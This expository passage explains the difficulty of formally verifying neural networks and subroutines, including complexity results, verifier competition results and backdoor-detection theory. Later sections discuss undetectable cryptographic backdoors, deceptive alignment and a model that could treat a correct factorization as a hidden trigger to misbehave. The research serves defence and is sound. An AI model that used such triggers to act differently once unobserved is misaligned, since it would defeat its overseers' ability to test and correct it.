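Designers may also want a guarantee that holds even if the weights change, for instance because of a hardware fault. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* proves that deciding whether permitted changes to the weights can cause a violation is at least as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations has a solution in real numbers. That problem is NP-hard and probably not in NP. The result holds even for networks without ReLU units, although these networks are easy to check when the weights are fixed. In a network with several layers, the output contains products of weights from different layers, so the constraints are no longer linear once the weights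 can vary.

### Networks with rounded numbers

Developers often quantize a network before deploying it, storing its numbers in fewer bits, often 4 to 8, so that it needs fewer computing resources. With real numbers, a ReLU has two linear pieces. After rounding, it becomes a step function, and the number of steps can be exponential in the number of bits, which makes methods based on linear programming very inefficient.

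But proving that influence is in NP becomes simpler. An input now has a limited number of digits, so it can serve as the certificate, and checking it takes one run of the network.

Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić (2020) nevertheless proved in *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)* that verifying quantized networks is PSPACE-hard, and concluded that it is harder than verifying networks with real numbers. Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer (2026) argue in *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* that this result is widely misunderstood, and they classify the problem by how the question is written.

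In their classification, the property to check can be a set of linear inequalities or a formula in bit-vector logic, which can refer to individual bits of a number. The class NEXPTIME resembles NP, but its certificates can be exponentially long and checking them can take exponential time.

| Network in the question | Linear inequalities | Bit-vector logic |
|---|---|---|
| Exact fractions | NP-complete | Not applicable |
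| Already rounded | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Exact fractions, plus a fixed-point format for rounding them | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Exact fractions, plus a floating-point format with a constant exponent width | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Exact fractions, plus any floating-point format | NP-complete | PSPACE-hard and in NEXPTIME |

In the last three rows, the question includes the format's width in bits, written as an ordinary number. A width of one million bits takes only 20 bits to write down, so a single input to the network can be exponentially longer than the question. Henzinger and colleagues use this in their proof. They start from statements of the form "for every a there is a b such that...", which are PSPACE-complete to decide. Each number in their network is long enough to hold a table that gives the right value of b for every combination of the variables before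 it.

In the table, the higher complexity appears only when the question uses bit-vector logic and also states the width separately. With linear inequalities, the problem is NP-complete in every row, and with bit-vector logic, it is still NP-complete if the network is already rounded. Henzinger and colleagues attribute the extra difficulty to quantization, and Alsmann and colleagues attribute it to bit-vector logic, but these results suggest that neither explanation is sufficient.

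Neither condition is likely to apply to a whitelist, because "the output is at least τ" is a linear inequality and real hardware uses widths such as 8, 16 or 32 bits. For these questions, deciding whether the network can influence the decision is still NP-complete after quantization.

### Transformers and explanations

The input can also serve as the certificate for a transformer with fixed precision and a limited context window. The certificate is a text that makes the subroutine return 1, and a checker confirms it by running the transformer once. Influence is therefore in NP if the window's length in tokens counts toward the size of the question. If the question gives that length only as a number, the text can be exponentially longer than the question, and this argument places the problem only in NEXPTIME.

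Deciding influence is also NP-hard for transformers that contain ReLU units. An attention layer can collect n yes-or-no tokens at a single position, and the ReLU units that follow can check the clauses of a formula, as in the construction above.

A set of features is a sufficient reason for a network's answer if no change to the other features can alter that answer. Checking this is another reachability problem. Finding a small sufficient reason is harder, at the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, but designers who only need to prove non-influence can avoid that problem.

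### The network that actually runs

Most verification tools analyze an idealized network that computes with exact real numbers. A deployed network usually uses floating-point arithmetic, which keeps a limited number of digits and rounds after each operation, so the result can depend on the order of the operations. In a common 64-bit format, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 0 if the computer works from left to right, because the format cannot represent 2⁵³ + 1 and the sum is rounded to 2⁵³. If the computer subtracts first, the result is 1. Hardware that performs many additions in parallel may use a different order each time.

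Differences between a network's idealized version and its floating-point version can invalidate a proof. Henzinger and colleagues cite work by Kai Jia and Martin Rinard, who found inputs that fooled the floating-point version of a network even though a tool had proved the idealized version robust.

In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) proved more generally that a verifier can be right about every idealized network and still be wrong about deployed ones. They also tested several well-known verifiers on networks they had designed for this purpose, and none of the verifiers correctly bounded the deployed networks' outputs. Running the verifier itself with exact arithmetic does not solve the problem, because its proof would still be about the idealized network.

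If the order of operations can vary, S may return different answers to the same input. A proof of non-influence then has to cover every answer S might return to each admissible input.

Szász and colleagues argue that verifying the deployed network requires much more computation, but this doesn't necessarily put the problem in a higher complexity class. If the possible orders of operations are easy to describe and check, a certificate for influence can include the order along with the input, so the problem of detecting influence remains in NP.

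Designers can sometimes avoid the problem by leaving a margin. If a proof shows that the idealized network stays below the threshold by more than the largest possible rounding error, the deployed network stays below it too. Designers can also use fixed-point arithmetic, which Szász and colleagues suggest because it can keep rounding errors within known bounds. Fixed-point numbers are essentially integers, so adding them in a different order gives the same total unless a number becomes too large for the format.

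## Does worst-case hardness stop verification in practice?

NP-hardness concerns the worst case, and the hardest circuits and networks may be ones that no designer ever needs to vet. The satisfiability problem, which is NP-complete, is a good reason to take this objection seriously. SAT solvers are programs that look for an assignment that makes a formula true. Nordström (2017), in *Understanding CDCL Through Lens of Proof Complexity*, notes that the best ones can handle formulas with millions of variables. A formula with one million variables has about 10³⁰¹⁰³⁰ possible assignments, so the solvers don't try them all.

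To check the circuit in the running example, designers can translate it into a formula and run a SAT solver on the formula. If the solver finds that no assignment makes the formula true, S has non-influence.

The solvers are not guaranteed to finish, though. University of Waterloo's *Satisfiability Solving* notes that some problems with fewer than 100 variables are too hard for any current algorithm. A formula's size is therefore a poor predictor of solving time.

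### Clause learning

Most modern solvers use a method called conflict-driven clause learning, or CDCL:

1. Pick a variable and guess its value.
2. Work out what follows. If every part of a clause except one is false, the remaining part must be true.
3. If some clause ends up false, trace which guesses caused the conflict, and add a new clause that rules out that combination.
4. Go back to the earliest point at which the new clause forces a value, and continue from there.

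For example, suppose a formula contains the clauses "not a or not b or c" and "not a or not b or not c". The solver guesses that a is true, then guesses values for 20 unrelated variables, then guesses that b is true. One clause now requires c to be true and the other requires it to be false. Only the guesses for a and b caused this, so the solver adds the clause "not a or not b", returns to the point just after it guessed a, and sets b to false. Without the new clause, a solver that always changes its latest guess first could run into the same conflict about a million times, once for each combination of values of the 20 unrelated variables.

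This saves a lot of work when conflicts have short explanations. Formulas that describe hardware or software often seem to have this structure, perhaps because each gate or line of code interacts directly with only a few others. But nobody fully understands why the solvers do so well, and Nordström's slides pose it as an open question.

Some simple formulas defeat clause learning. University of Washington's *CDCL*, a set of course notes, mentions the pigeonhole problem, which asks whether n + 1 pigeons can fit into n holes without sharing. A person can settle this by counting. Armin Haken proved in 1985 that any proof of the kind these solvers construct needs exponentially many steps. (A vendor who wanted to block vetting could build such a problem into a subroutine on purpose.)

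### Bounds and branching

Tools that verify neural networks also split a problem into cases, but they first calculate limits on the output, which can rule out many cases at once. Consider a network with three ReLU units and two inputs between 0 and 1:

N(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁) + ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1).

Suppose S returns 1 if N is at least 1.75. The highest output is actually 1, so S has non-influence. A verifier could prove this as follows:

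1. **Intervals.** The input to each ReLU lies between −1 and 1, so each ReLU returns at most 1, and N is at most 3. This is too high to prove anything.
2. **Straight lines.** For z between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) is never above the line (z + 1)/2. Replacing all three ReLUs with their lines gives N ≤ 1 + (x₁ + x₂)/2, which is at most 2. This is better because x₁ and x₂ partly cancel, but it is still above 1.75.
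3. **Branching.** Split the problem according to whether the first unit is active. If it is, x₁ is at least x₂, so the second unit returns 0. Using the line only for the third unit gives N ≤ 1.5x₁ − 0.5x₂, which is at most 1.5. If the first unit is inactive, the same argument with x₁ and x₂ exchanged also gives 1.5.

Both cases stay below the threshold, so the proof needs only two cases, although the three units have eight combinations of active and inactive. If the threshold were 1.25, the verifier would also have to split the third unit, which would give four cases with a limit of 1 in each.

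The first two steps are examples of bound propagation. In a deeper network, the limits for one layer become the input ranges for the next, so any slack accumulates. Branch-and-bound repeats the third step until every case is below the threshold or the verifier finds an input that reaches it. Some units never need splitting because their input range lies entirely above or below 0. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) calls these units stable.

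Other tools describe the possible values with more flexible shapes than intervals. A common choice is the zonotope, which *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) presents as an efficient extension of interval arithmetic. A zonotope records how several quantities depend on the same underlying variables, so it can also account for cancellation. *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (2024) adds linear constraints to zonotopes to tighten the approximation and represent each branch.

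A verifier can fail for three reasons:

- **Search:** it runs out of time with cases left to check.
- **Loose bounds:** the limits it calculates are too wide to prove a property that is in fact true.
- **A missing property:** nobody has stated precisely what it should prove.

A verifier for ReLU networks that splits every unstable unit eventually gets an exact answer, even if its bounds are loose. However, loose bounds lead to more splits, and each extra split can double the number of cases to check.

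### The 2026 competition

Researchers compare these tools each year in a competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports results for 13 tools, which the organizers ran on cloud computers of equal cost, most with a single GPU. Each question consists of a network, a property to prove or refute, and a time limit.

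The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track, or 94%. It proved 1,982 properties and found counterexamples to 1,182. Nearly a third of the questions concern sentence classifiers with only about 4,000 parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), and without them the share drops to 91%. Vibecheck came second, settling 3,108. Its developers built it in two months using Claude Code, an AI programming tool.

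The table gives α,β-CROWN's results on some of the benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Time limit per question | Proved | Refuted | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 116 seconds | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Sentence classification (safeNLP) | 4,000 | 30 | 20 seconds | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Formulas turned into networks (SAT ReLU) | 100–35,000 | 2–100 | About 100 seconds | 50 | 50 | 0 |
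| Large image classifier (VGG-16) | 138 million | 150,528 | 20 minutes on average | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Image classifier (TinyImageNet) | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 100 seconds | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Image classifiers (CIFAR-100) | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 100 seconds | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Small image transformers (ViT) | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 100 seconds | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic-sign recognition | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,288 | 8 minutes | 0 | 36 | 9 |

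The collision-avoidance networks are the clearest case in which worst-case hardness did not stop verification. Each has 300 ReLU units, so there are up to 2³⁰⁰ (about 2 × 10⁹⁰) combinations of active and inactive units. When researchers first studied the verification questions about these networks, runs took anywhere from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 questions, and many of α,β-CROWN's proofs took about two seconds. The networks have only five inputs, which helps because a verifier can split the input ranges instead of splitting units one by one.

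The number of parameters in a network does not predict which questions about it are hard. α,β-CROWN settled every question about a network with 138 million parameters but failed to settle 77 of 200 questions about transformers with fewer than 80,000. Some of the questions about the large network allow only a single pixel to change, which leaves most of its units stable. Transformers multiply quantities and use softmax, and straight lines approximate both operations poorly, so loose bounds are the likely cause of many failures on transformers.

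The shares in the table are not success rates for typical questions, because the CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and transformer benchmarks exclude questions that simple bounds could already settle. But most of the image questions only ask whether small changes to one particular image can change its label, and the transformer benchmark allows each pixel to change by at most 1/255 of its range. Non-influence would have to hold for every image that the designers consider admissible.

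The results also show that a tool can find influence without being able to rule it out. The SAT ReLU benchmark turns 100 random 3-SAT formulas, half of them satisfiable, into networks, using gadgets like those in the NP-hardness proof. Four tools settled all 100 questions. Two others, NNV and n2v, found an input that demonstrates influence in all 50 networks built from satisfiable formulas, but did not prove any of the other 50 networks harmless.

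The entry SuperSimple gives a rough idea of how much branching contributes. It searches for a counterexample, calculates bounds once without splitting any units, and returns "unknown" if the bounds are too loose. It found 1,007 counterexamples, not many fewer than the winner, but only 544 proofs. The comparison is imperfect because SuperSimple ran without a GPU. Since it never searches through cases, its missing proofs are due to loose bounds. But it settled 149 of 150 questions on a benchmark of malware classifiers, so simple methods are sometimes enough.

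A designer who relies on such a tool for a whitelist also needs it to be right, because a false proof is worse than a timeout. The organizers can check a counterexample by running the network, but they accept a claimed proof unless another tool produces a valid counterexample. A tool called ACT claimed all 200 proofs on the transformer benchmark, far more than any other tool. The benchmark's creators had already removed the questions with easily found counterexamples, so an unsound tool could go undetected. NeuralSAT, which came fourth overall, received penalties for 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample.

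Progress from one year to the next is hard to measure because the benchmarks change. The main track had 16 in 2025 and 24 in 2026. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) does include one specific example of improvement, in which the α,β-CROWN team reported that a new way of discarding parts of the input range more than halved the running time for networks used to prove that a controller is stable.

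Spreading the work over many processors, the subject of *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026), can make larger networks manageable. But if every split doubles the number of cases, a thousand times as much computing power allows only about ten more splits.

### Training networks to be easier to verify

Designers can make a network easier to verify by the way they train it. In certified training, each step calculates bounds on the network's outputs for slightly altered versions of an image, then adjusts the weights so that even the worst output within those bounds gives the right label. This favors networks for which the bounds are tight.

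For the 2026 competition, Konstantin Kaulen trained six image classifiers this way and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Two of them classify the small photographs in the CIFAR-10 dataset and should withstand changes of up to 2/255 in each pixel:

| | Standard network | Wider network |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on the original image | 83.54% | 85.37% |
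| Correct, and proved to withstand the changes | 66.04% | 60.28% |
| Verifier ran out of time | 6.58% | 14.33% |
| Correct, but some change alters the label | 10.92% | 10.76% |

(The last row follows by subtraction, since an image the network already gets wrong needs no search.) The wider network is just as robust as far as anyone can tell, because the share of images with a known harmful change is almost the same, but the verifier ran out of time more than twice as often. The extra failures are therefore mostly due to the search rather than a flaw in the network.

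Across the six networks, the verifier timed out on 2,994 of 60,000 images, or about 5%. Kaulen argues that this has become a major bottleneck, since better training is of limited use if nobody can prove the resulting guarantees.

Certified training also lowers accuracy. Ordinary classifiers get more than 95% of CIFAR-10 images right, while the best of Kaulen's networks for changes of up to 8/255 gets 57.74% right. A subroutine that only has to avoid triggering one decision might lose less accuracy, because the training could concentrate on that one output, but these experiments did not test that.

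### Compact proofs

Another approach is to use an understanding of how a network works to shorten the proof. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a trained network's behavior in terms of the steps it carries out internally. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), by Jason Gross and colleagues, applied it to small transformers with a single attention layer, whose task was to return the largest of K numbers.

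Suppose each input has K numbers, each with 64 possible values. For K = 4, the most direct proof is to run the network on all 64⁴ inputs, or about 17 million, which gives its exact accuracy. With K = 20, there would be about 10³⁶ inputs.

Suppose we discover that the network pays most attention to the largest number and copies it to the output. In a network this simple, the attention that a number receives depends mainly on that number and the last one in the list. We can therefore prove that larger numbers receive more attention by checking every combination of a larger number, a smaller number and a last number. There are at most 64³ combinations, or about 262,000, regardless of K. We must also prove that the copying works.

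The shorter proof gives a weaker result because the explanation never describes the network perfectly, and the proof has to allow for the worst case in everything the explanation leaves out. Gross and colleagues compared proofs based on different amounts of understanding. They found preliminary evidence that understanding makes shorter proofs possible, and that more faithful explanations give tighter lower bounds on accuracy. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), which also cites later work by Wu and colleagues and by Jaburi and colleagues, recommends the method as a test of whether an explanation is accurate and simple.

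The main obstacle was what Gross and colleagues call compounding structureless errors, which are small, patternless deviations from the explanation. In practice they may largely cancel out, but a proof can't rely on this without examining them in detail, so it adds up their worst cases at every step. Compact proofs therefore replace an exponential search with loose bounds, which are likely to get looser as networks get deeper.

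This is a bigger problem for non-influence than for accuracy. A proof that a network is right on at least 90% of inputs is informative even if the true figure is 99%, but a proof that S returns 0 on at least 90% of inputs is not enough to whitelist S. Gross and colleagues suggest replacing worst-case assumptions with estimates of typical behavior. This might give more realistic figures, but the result would no longer be a proof.

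### Language models

Large language models can have a trillion parameters or more, several thousand times as many as the largest network in the competition. Size is only part of the difficulty. Ladner and Althoff (2026) report in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* that verifiers do not yet scale to the full model, even for models the size of the smallest GPT-2. That language model, from 2019, has about 124 million parameters, slightly fewer than the image classifier on which α,β-CROWN settled every question.

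Ladner and Althoff therefore verified one layer at a time, in models with up to about two billion parameters. They wanted to know how closely a simpler, more readable network matches the part of the model it is supposed to explain. For each layer, they collected the internal values produced by rephrased versions of a sentence and took the smallest convex region containing them. They then proved an upper limit on the mismatch within that region.

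Proofs like this do not combine into a guarantee about the whole model, because the regions they cover come from examples, and an unusual sentence might produce values outside them. A guarantee would require starting with a set of possible sentences and calculating bounds through every earlier layer, so that each layer's region provably contains every value that can reach it.

Training for verification helped here too. Retraining one of GPT-2's readable networks reduced the proved limit on the mismatch by about 90%. But only two or three of the retrained network's 20 most active features could be proved to stay among the most active when the sentence changed. Ladner and Althoff attribute this to instability in GPT-2 itself, which tighter bounds can't remove. GPT-2 changed its prediction of the next word for 21% of the smallest rewordings.

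Designers could verify a small component instead. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) examines classifiers that read a language model's internal representation of a prompt and flag harmful requests. It describes the representations of harmful prompts as regions or probability distributions, so that a computer can check whether a classifier flags them. With harmful prompts modeled as a probability distribution, the classifiers provably covered 90% of the distribution for GPT-2, 80% for Llama 3.1 8B and 55% for BERT. These figures apply to real prompts only to the extent that the distribution represents them, including prompts that nobody has written yet.

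For language models, one obstacle is the lack of a formally defined property to verify. According to *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), nobody has developed an adequate mathematical model of how text can change while keeping its meaning. It also states that current formal methods work only on small networks, although it expects them to become feasible for individual properties of models with billions of parameters. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) aims to rigorously bound the probability of unsafe output, a weaker guarantee that could be useful where proving that something never happens is infeasible.

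With a whitelist, a precise property to prove is missing only in some cases. "The model never returns 1 on any text of up to 1,000 tokens" is precise, but nobody can prove it for a large model because the search is too large and the bounds are too loose. The statement may well be false, because some meaningless string of tokens might make the model return 1. If designers therefore limit the guarantee to texts that a user might plausibly write, they need to define those texts formally before a verifier can begin.

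## Can a subroutine be hard to vet by design?

A vendor who wants to keep designers from vetting a subroutine needs more than NP-hardness. NP-hardness is a form of worst-case hardness, so the hard instances may be rare and nobody may know how to find them. A problem has average-case hardness if someone can quickly generate random instances on which every fast method does barely better than guessing.

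Cryptography depends on average-case hardness, not just worst-case hardness, because a secret key picked at random must itself be hard to guess. Random instances are not necessarily hard, as the random formulas in the 2026 verification competition showed. Nobody has proved that any problem in NP is hard on average, even assuming that P differs from NP.

### One-way functions

The one-way functions used in research on obfuscation are hard to invert in this average-case sense. Given the output for a random input, every fast algorithm has only a negligible chance of finding an input that produces it. The usual example is multiplying two large random primes. A computer can do this in a fraction of a second, but no known method lets an ordinary computer recover the primes from their product in a reasonable time.

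Suppose S stores the product N of two secret primes and returns 1 only if its input is two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is N. Anyone can fully understand this code, but finding an input that makes S return 1 means factoring N. The online discussion *some thoughts about deceptive mesaoptimization* credits the alignment researcher Paul Christiano with a version that uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody has publicly factored. If a model misbehaves only when it sees the factors, then training it against the worst inputs a search can find will not remove the misbehavior.

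However, this S is easy to vet. A fast primality test shows that N is not prime, so the factors exist and S has influence. The designers can reject S without finding the trigger.

Hiding whether a trigger exists requires a pseudorandom generator, which stretches a short random string into a longer one that no fast algorithm can tell from a truly random one. Cryptographers can build such a generator from any one-way function. Let G be a generator that turns n bits into 2n bits, and suppose S stores a 2n-bit string y and returns 1 if G(x) = y.

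- If the vendor picked a secret k and set y = G(k), S returns 1 on input k and has influence.
- If the vendor picked y at random, S almost certainly has non-influence, because G can produce at most 2ⁿ of the 2²ⁿ possible strings. For n = 128, the chance of an accidental trigger is at most 1 in 2¹²⁸.

A fast test that could tell these cases apart would break the generator. Letting the test answer "don't know" doesn't help much. If it never clears a subroutine that has a trigger, it can clear only a negligible share of the harmless ones, since otherwise it could be used to distinguish random strings from the generator's output.

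A ban on subroutines that contain such a comparison would be hard to enforce, because a vendor can obfuscate the code to hide the comparison. The ban would also exclude some useful programs. A login module, for example, usually stores the output of a one-way function instead of the password. It then applies the same function to whatever a user enters and compares the two outputs.

A learned network can also hide a backdoor, a change that makes it behave differently on inputs that contain a secret trigger. Shafi Goldwasser and co-authors proved in 2022 that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone who trains a model can plant a backdoor that no fast algorithm can detect by examining the model.

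### A game between an attacker and a defender

The defender's task may be easier once the suspicious input is available. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies this question. It comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI alignment. In the running example, detection is then trivial, because the decision program can check whether S returned 1. Detection is harder when S is supposed to give varied answers, as an image classifier does, because a wrong answer then looks like any other.

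The game uses a class F of functions that return 0 or 1, such as all decision trees of a certain size:

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a probability distribution over inputs and an original function f from F.
2. A trigger x* is drawn at random from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses an altered function f* from F. It must give the wrong answer on x*, but it may differ from f on at most a fraction ε of inputs.
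4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with x*, each with probability 1/2, and has to say which.

The defender can read the function's full description and run it on other random inputs. A defender who guesses wins half the time. A class of functions is defendable if the defender can use some method to win almost every time.

The defender has a chance because the trigger is random. An attacker who could choose the trigger would take two functions that rarely differ and pick an input on which they do. Either function could then be the original, and the defender would have no basis for telling which. The attacker must also commit to f before seeing x*. Otherwise, the attacker could choose an f that already has an oddity at x* and produce f* by removing the oddity.

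### Defense with unlimited computation

With no limit on computing time, the outcome depends on the VC (Vapnik-Chervonenkis) dimension of F. This is the size of the largest set of inputs for which each possible pattern of answers matches some function in F. For example, the functions that return 1 when a number is at least some threshold have VC dimension 1, because no threshold gives 1 on a smaller number and 0 on a larger one. ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* puts the VC dimension of neural networks at roughly their number of parameters.

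Christiano and colleagues proved that some defender wins with probability at least 1 − 15vε, where v is the VC dimension and ε is the fraction of inputs the attacker may change. They also proved that no defender can guarantee more than the larger of 1/2, which guessing achieves, and 1 − (v − 1)ε/2. If v is a million and the attacker may change one input in a billion, the defender can win at least 98.5% of the time. If the attacker may change one input in a million, no defender can guarantee winning much more than 50% of the time.

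The winning method learns a cleaner copy of the suspect function:

1. Run the suspect function on about 1/(5ε) random inputs.
2. Learn a new function from the results and use it to predict the answer on the input in question.
3. Repeat with fresh random inputs and take a majority vote.
4. Raise an alarm if the vote differs from the suspect function's own answer.

Each round has at most a 20% chance of including an input that the attacker changed. In the other rounds, all the data come from the original function f, so the learned copy usually predicts what f would have returned. This method fails if ε is too large compared with 1/v, because the attacker can choose v inputs on which F allows every pattern of answers, so changing one answer produces another member of F.

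### Defense in polynomial time

The learning step in that proof takes exponential time, but some classes have a much faster learner. A class is efficiently PAC learnable ("probably approximately correct") if a polynomial-time algorithm, given random examples of any function in the class, can with high probability produce a function that is wrong on only a small fraction of inputs. Christiano and colleagues showed that using such a learner in the same voting method gives a polynomial-time defense, provided ε is below a polynomially small limit.

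In an idealized model where every program can consult the same random function, Christiano and colleagues proved that defense can also be possible when learning is not. They conjecture that one-way functions are enough to give an example without that idealization.

For general circuits of polynomial size, no polynomial-time defense exists if one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation both exist. The proof uses a pseudorandom function, which turns each input into a bit that looks like a coin flip to anyone without the secret key. The function is also puncturable, meaning that the key's owner can make a modified key that works on every input except one and reveals nothing about the answer there. The attacker proceeds as follows:

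1. Pick a random key and let f be an obfuscated circuit that computes the pseudorandom function.
2. After learning x*, puncture the key at x*.
3. Let f* be an obfuscated circuit that uses the punctured key on all other inputs and stores the wrong answer for x* as a constant.

The proof that the defender fails uses a third circuit, g, built like f* but with the right answer stored. Since g computes the same function as f, obfuscation makes the two indistinguishable. The circuits g and f* differ only in one stored bit. The punctured key reveals nothing about the correct value of that bit, so no fast algorithm can tell whether the stored value is right. The defender therefore does only negligibly better than guessing, even with both the code and the trigger.

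A defender with unlimited computing time would almost always win this game, because the VC dimension of these circuits is only polynomial in n and f* differs from f on one input in 2ⁿ. The theorem rules out a fast defense that covers all polynomial-size circuits, but fast defenses may still exist for many smaller classes.

### Decision trees

A decision tree tests one input bit at a time and follows a branch until it reaches a leaf, which holds the answer. Christiano and colleagues found a very fast defense for decision trees of polynomial size, but their proof covers only uniformly random inputs. The defender follows the input's path and raises an alarm if the path is too long.

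Suppose each tree has at most 1,000 leaves and the defender wants to be right 99% of the time. The defender raises an alarm if the path tests at least 17 different bits. A random input reaches the leaf at the end of any one such path with probability at most 2⁻¹⁷, or about 1 in 131,000, so even 1,000 such leaves would cause false alarms on less than 1% of inputs.

The rule catches backdoors because a short path covers many inputs. If x* had a short path in both the original tree and the altered one, many other inputs would follow the same two paths, and the trees would disagree on all of them. When ε is below 1 in 10 billion, the attacker is not allowed that many disagreements. Since x* was random, its original path is probably short, in which case its altered path must be long.

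This defense examines how the function computed its answer, without learning a copy of the function. ARC calls such defenses mechanistic. They may be hard to extend even to Boolean formulas, which are circuits that use each intermediate result only once. Thomas Read found a counterexample to the obvious approach of flagging any input that causes a combination of values inside the formula that random inputs rarely cause. For any number of bits, his altered formula differs from a simple one on a single input, yet every gate receives every combination of values on at least an eighth of random inputs. It is not known whether formulas have any fast defense.

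*The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) studies a related setting in which the distribution is fixed but the attacker can choose particular inputs, and shows that a defense exists for every task with bounded VC dimension. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024) studies how to repair the model's answers without detecting the backdoor, and gives efficient methods for functions that are close to linear or to low-degree polynomials. It also proves that query access to a function does not make learning faster for general distributions, so efficient repair must rely on some property of the input distribution.

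### Could ordinary training produce such a subroutine?

Nobody chooses a secret key during ordinary training, but it might still produce a network that misbehaves only on inputs nobody can find. ARC studied backdoors partly as an analogy for deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well because it detects that it is in training. Signs that training is over correspond to the backdoor's trigger, and the model behaves differently once it detects them.

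ARC thinks ordinary training is rather unlikely to produce anything as precise as the circuit construction. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, gives a more formal reason for doubt. He considers attackers who can influence a model only through the labels on its training examples. If training on those labels installs a secret rule for recognizing triggers, then the training procedure is itself an efficient way to learn the rule. Training therefore cannot install a rule that no efficient algorithm can learn, and a defender with as many labeled examples can rerun the procedure to learn any rule it does install.

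Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. Under an easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. With 10,000 example triggers, the attacker's models applied the rule to new lists with 86–94% accuracy, and the defender's models recovered it with 85–93% accuracy. A harder rule gave every position a secret weight and depended on the remainder of the weighted sum. Both sides' accuracy then stayed at chance, about 50%, although the attacker's models had memorized most of their training examples.

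Extending this argument to ordinary training is an inference with a gap. The defender starts with labeled examples of triggers, but a one-way function can prevent the defender from obtaining any. The rule "these two numbers multiply to N" is simple to state and check, but nobody can produce an example without the factors. If no trigger appears in the training data, the labels provide no evidence about how the model will respond to one. Kaneko acknowledges that obtaining representative examples is a separate problem. When his defender had to find triggers by analyzing the model, it succeeded with triggers made of up to eight required strings, but most runs failed with ten.

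Training might not need to build cryptography into a capable model's weights. If the model can multiply large numbers, it can check a proposed factorization as part of its ordinary reasoning, and it could treat a correct one as its signal to misbehave. This assumes the model already has a reason to evade its overseers, so it doesn't explain how training would produce such a model.

Hard cases might also arise when nobody is trying to hide anything. Christiano uses the Fermat test as an example in ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* The test checks whether aⁿ and a leave the same remainder when divided by n, for a random a. Every prime passes, but so do Carmichael numbers such as 561 (3 × 11 × 17), which pass for every a because of a coincidence among their factors. If a network had learned only this test, its designers might have no way to tell from its workings whether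 a number passed because it was prime. Mathematicians did not find better tests until the 1970s.

Christiano worried that a model might predict reassuring camera images either because people are safe or because someone has tampered with the cameras. He knew of no case in which two clearly different mechanisms give the same output and no known fast method can tell them apart. But he gave only about a 20% chance that fast methods can always distinguish such mechanisms well enough to rule out this kind of tampering.

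There is little direct evidence on whether training produces backdoors with triggers that no fast search can find. According to Kaneko, every known cryptographic backdoor entered its model by some route other than the labels, such as direct changes to the weights. This suggests that such backdoors take deliberate effort, but if training did produce one, testing would not reveal its trigger. Trained networks are also hard for people to read, and ARC takes this kind of informal obfuscation seriously as a possible obstacle. It is much weaker than average-case hardness, though, because better methods of analysis might overcome it.

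Results about typical networks don't settle whether a subroutine can be hard to vet by design. ARC has since developed an algorithm that estimates a network's average output more efficiently than random sampling, but its accuracy is guaranteed only on average over possible weights. A trained network's weights are not chosen at random, and *Mechanistic Probability Estimation*, a researcher's notes on ARC's program, treats random, worst-case and trained instances as three separate problems. An average output, like random testing, also reveals almost nothing about a very rare trigger.

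Designers who train a subroutine themselves have an advantage over the defender in the game, because they can record the whole training process. In the circuit construction, a defender with the original key could compute the correct answer for any input and spot the trigger immediately. ARC suggests that a training record might help similarly, and proposes studying versions of the game where the defender sees how the attacker built the function.

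## Can a subroutine come with a proof that it is harmless?

Designers could avoid much of this work if the supplier of a subroutine gave them evidence they could check quickly. A single input on which the decision changes is enough to show influence, and it can be checked quickly, at least if inputs are short and programs are fast. Whitelisting a subroutine, however, requires evidence that no such input exists.

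A recent event in mathematics illustrates the difference. When a function made of polynomials maps points in space to other points, its Jacobian determinant measures how it stretches volume near each point. According to the Jacobian conjecture, if this determinant is the same everywhere and not zero, the function never sends two points to the same place. In July 2026, an Anthropic employee named Alpöge used the AI model Claude Fable 5 to find a three-dimensional counterexample. Fortune (2026) reported that others had verified it by the next morning. The conjecture could still be true in lower dimensions, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*. Proving it in two dimensions would take an argument that covers infinitely many functions, and nobody has found one.

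### Short proofs and the NP versus coNP question

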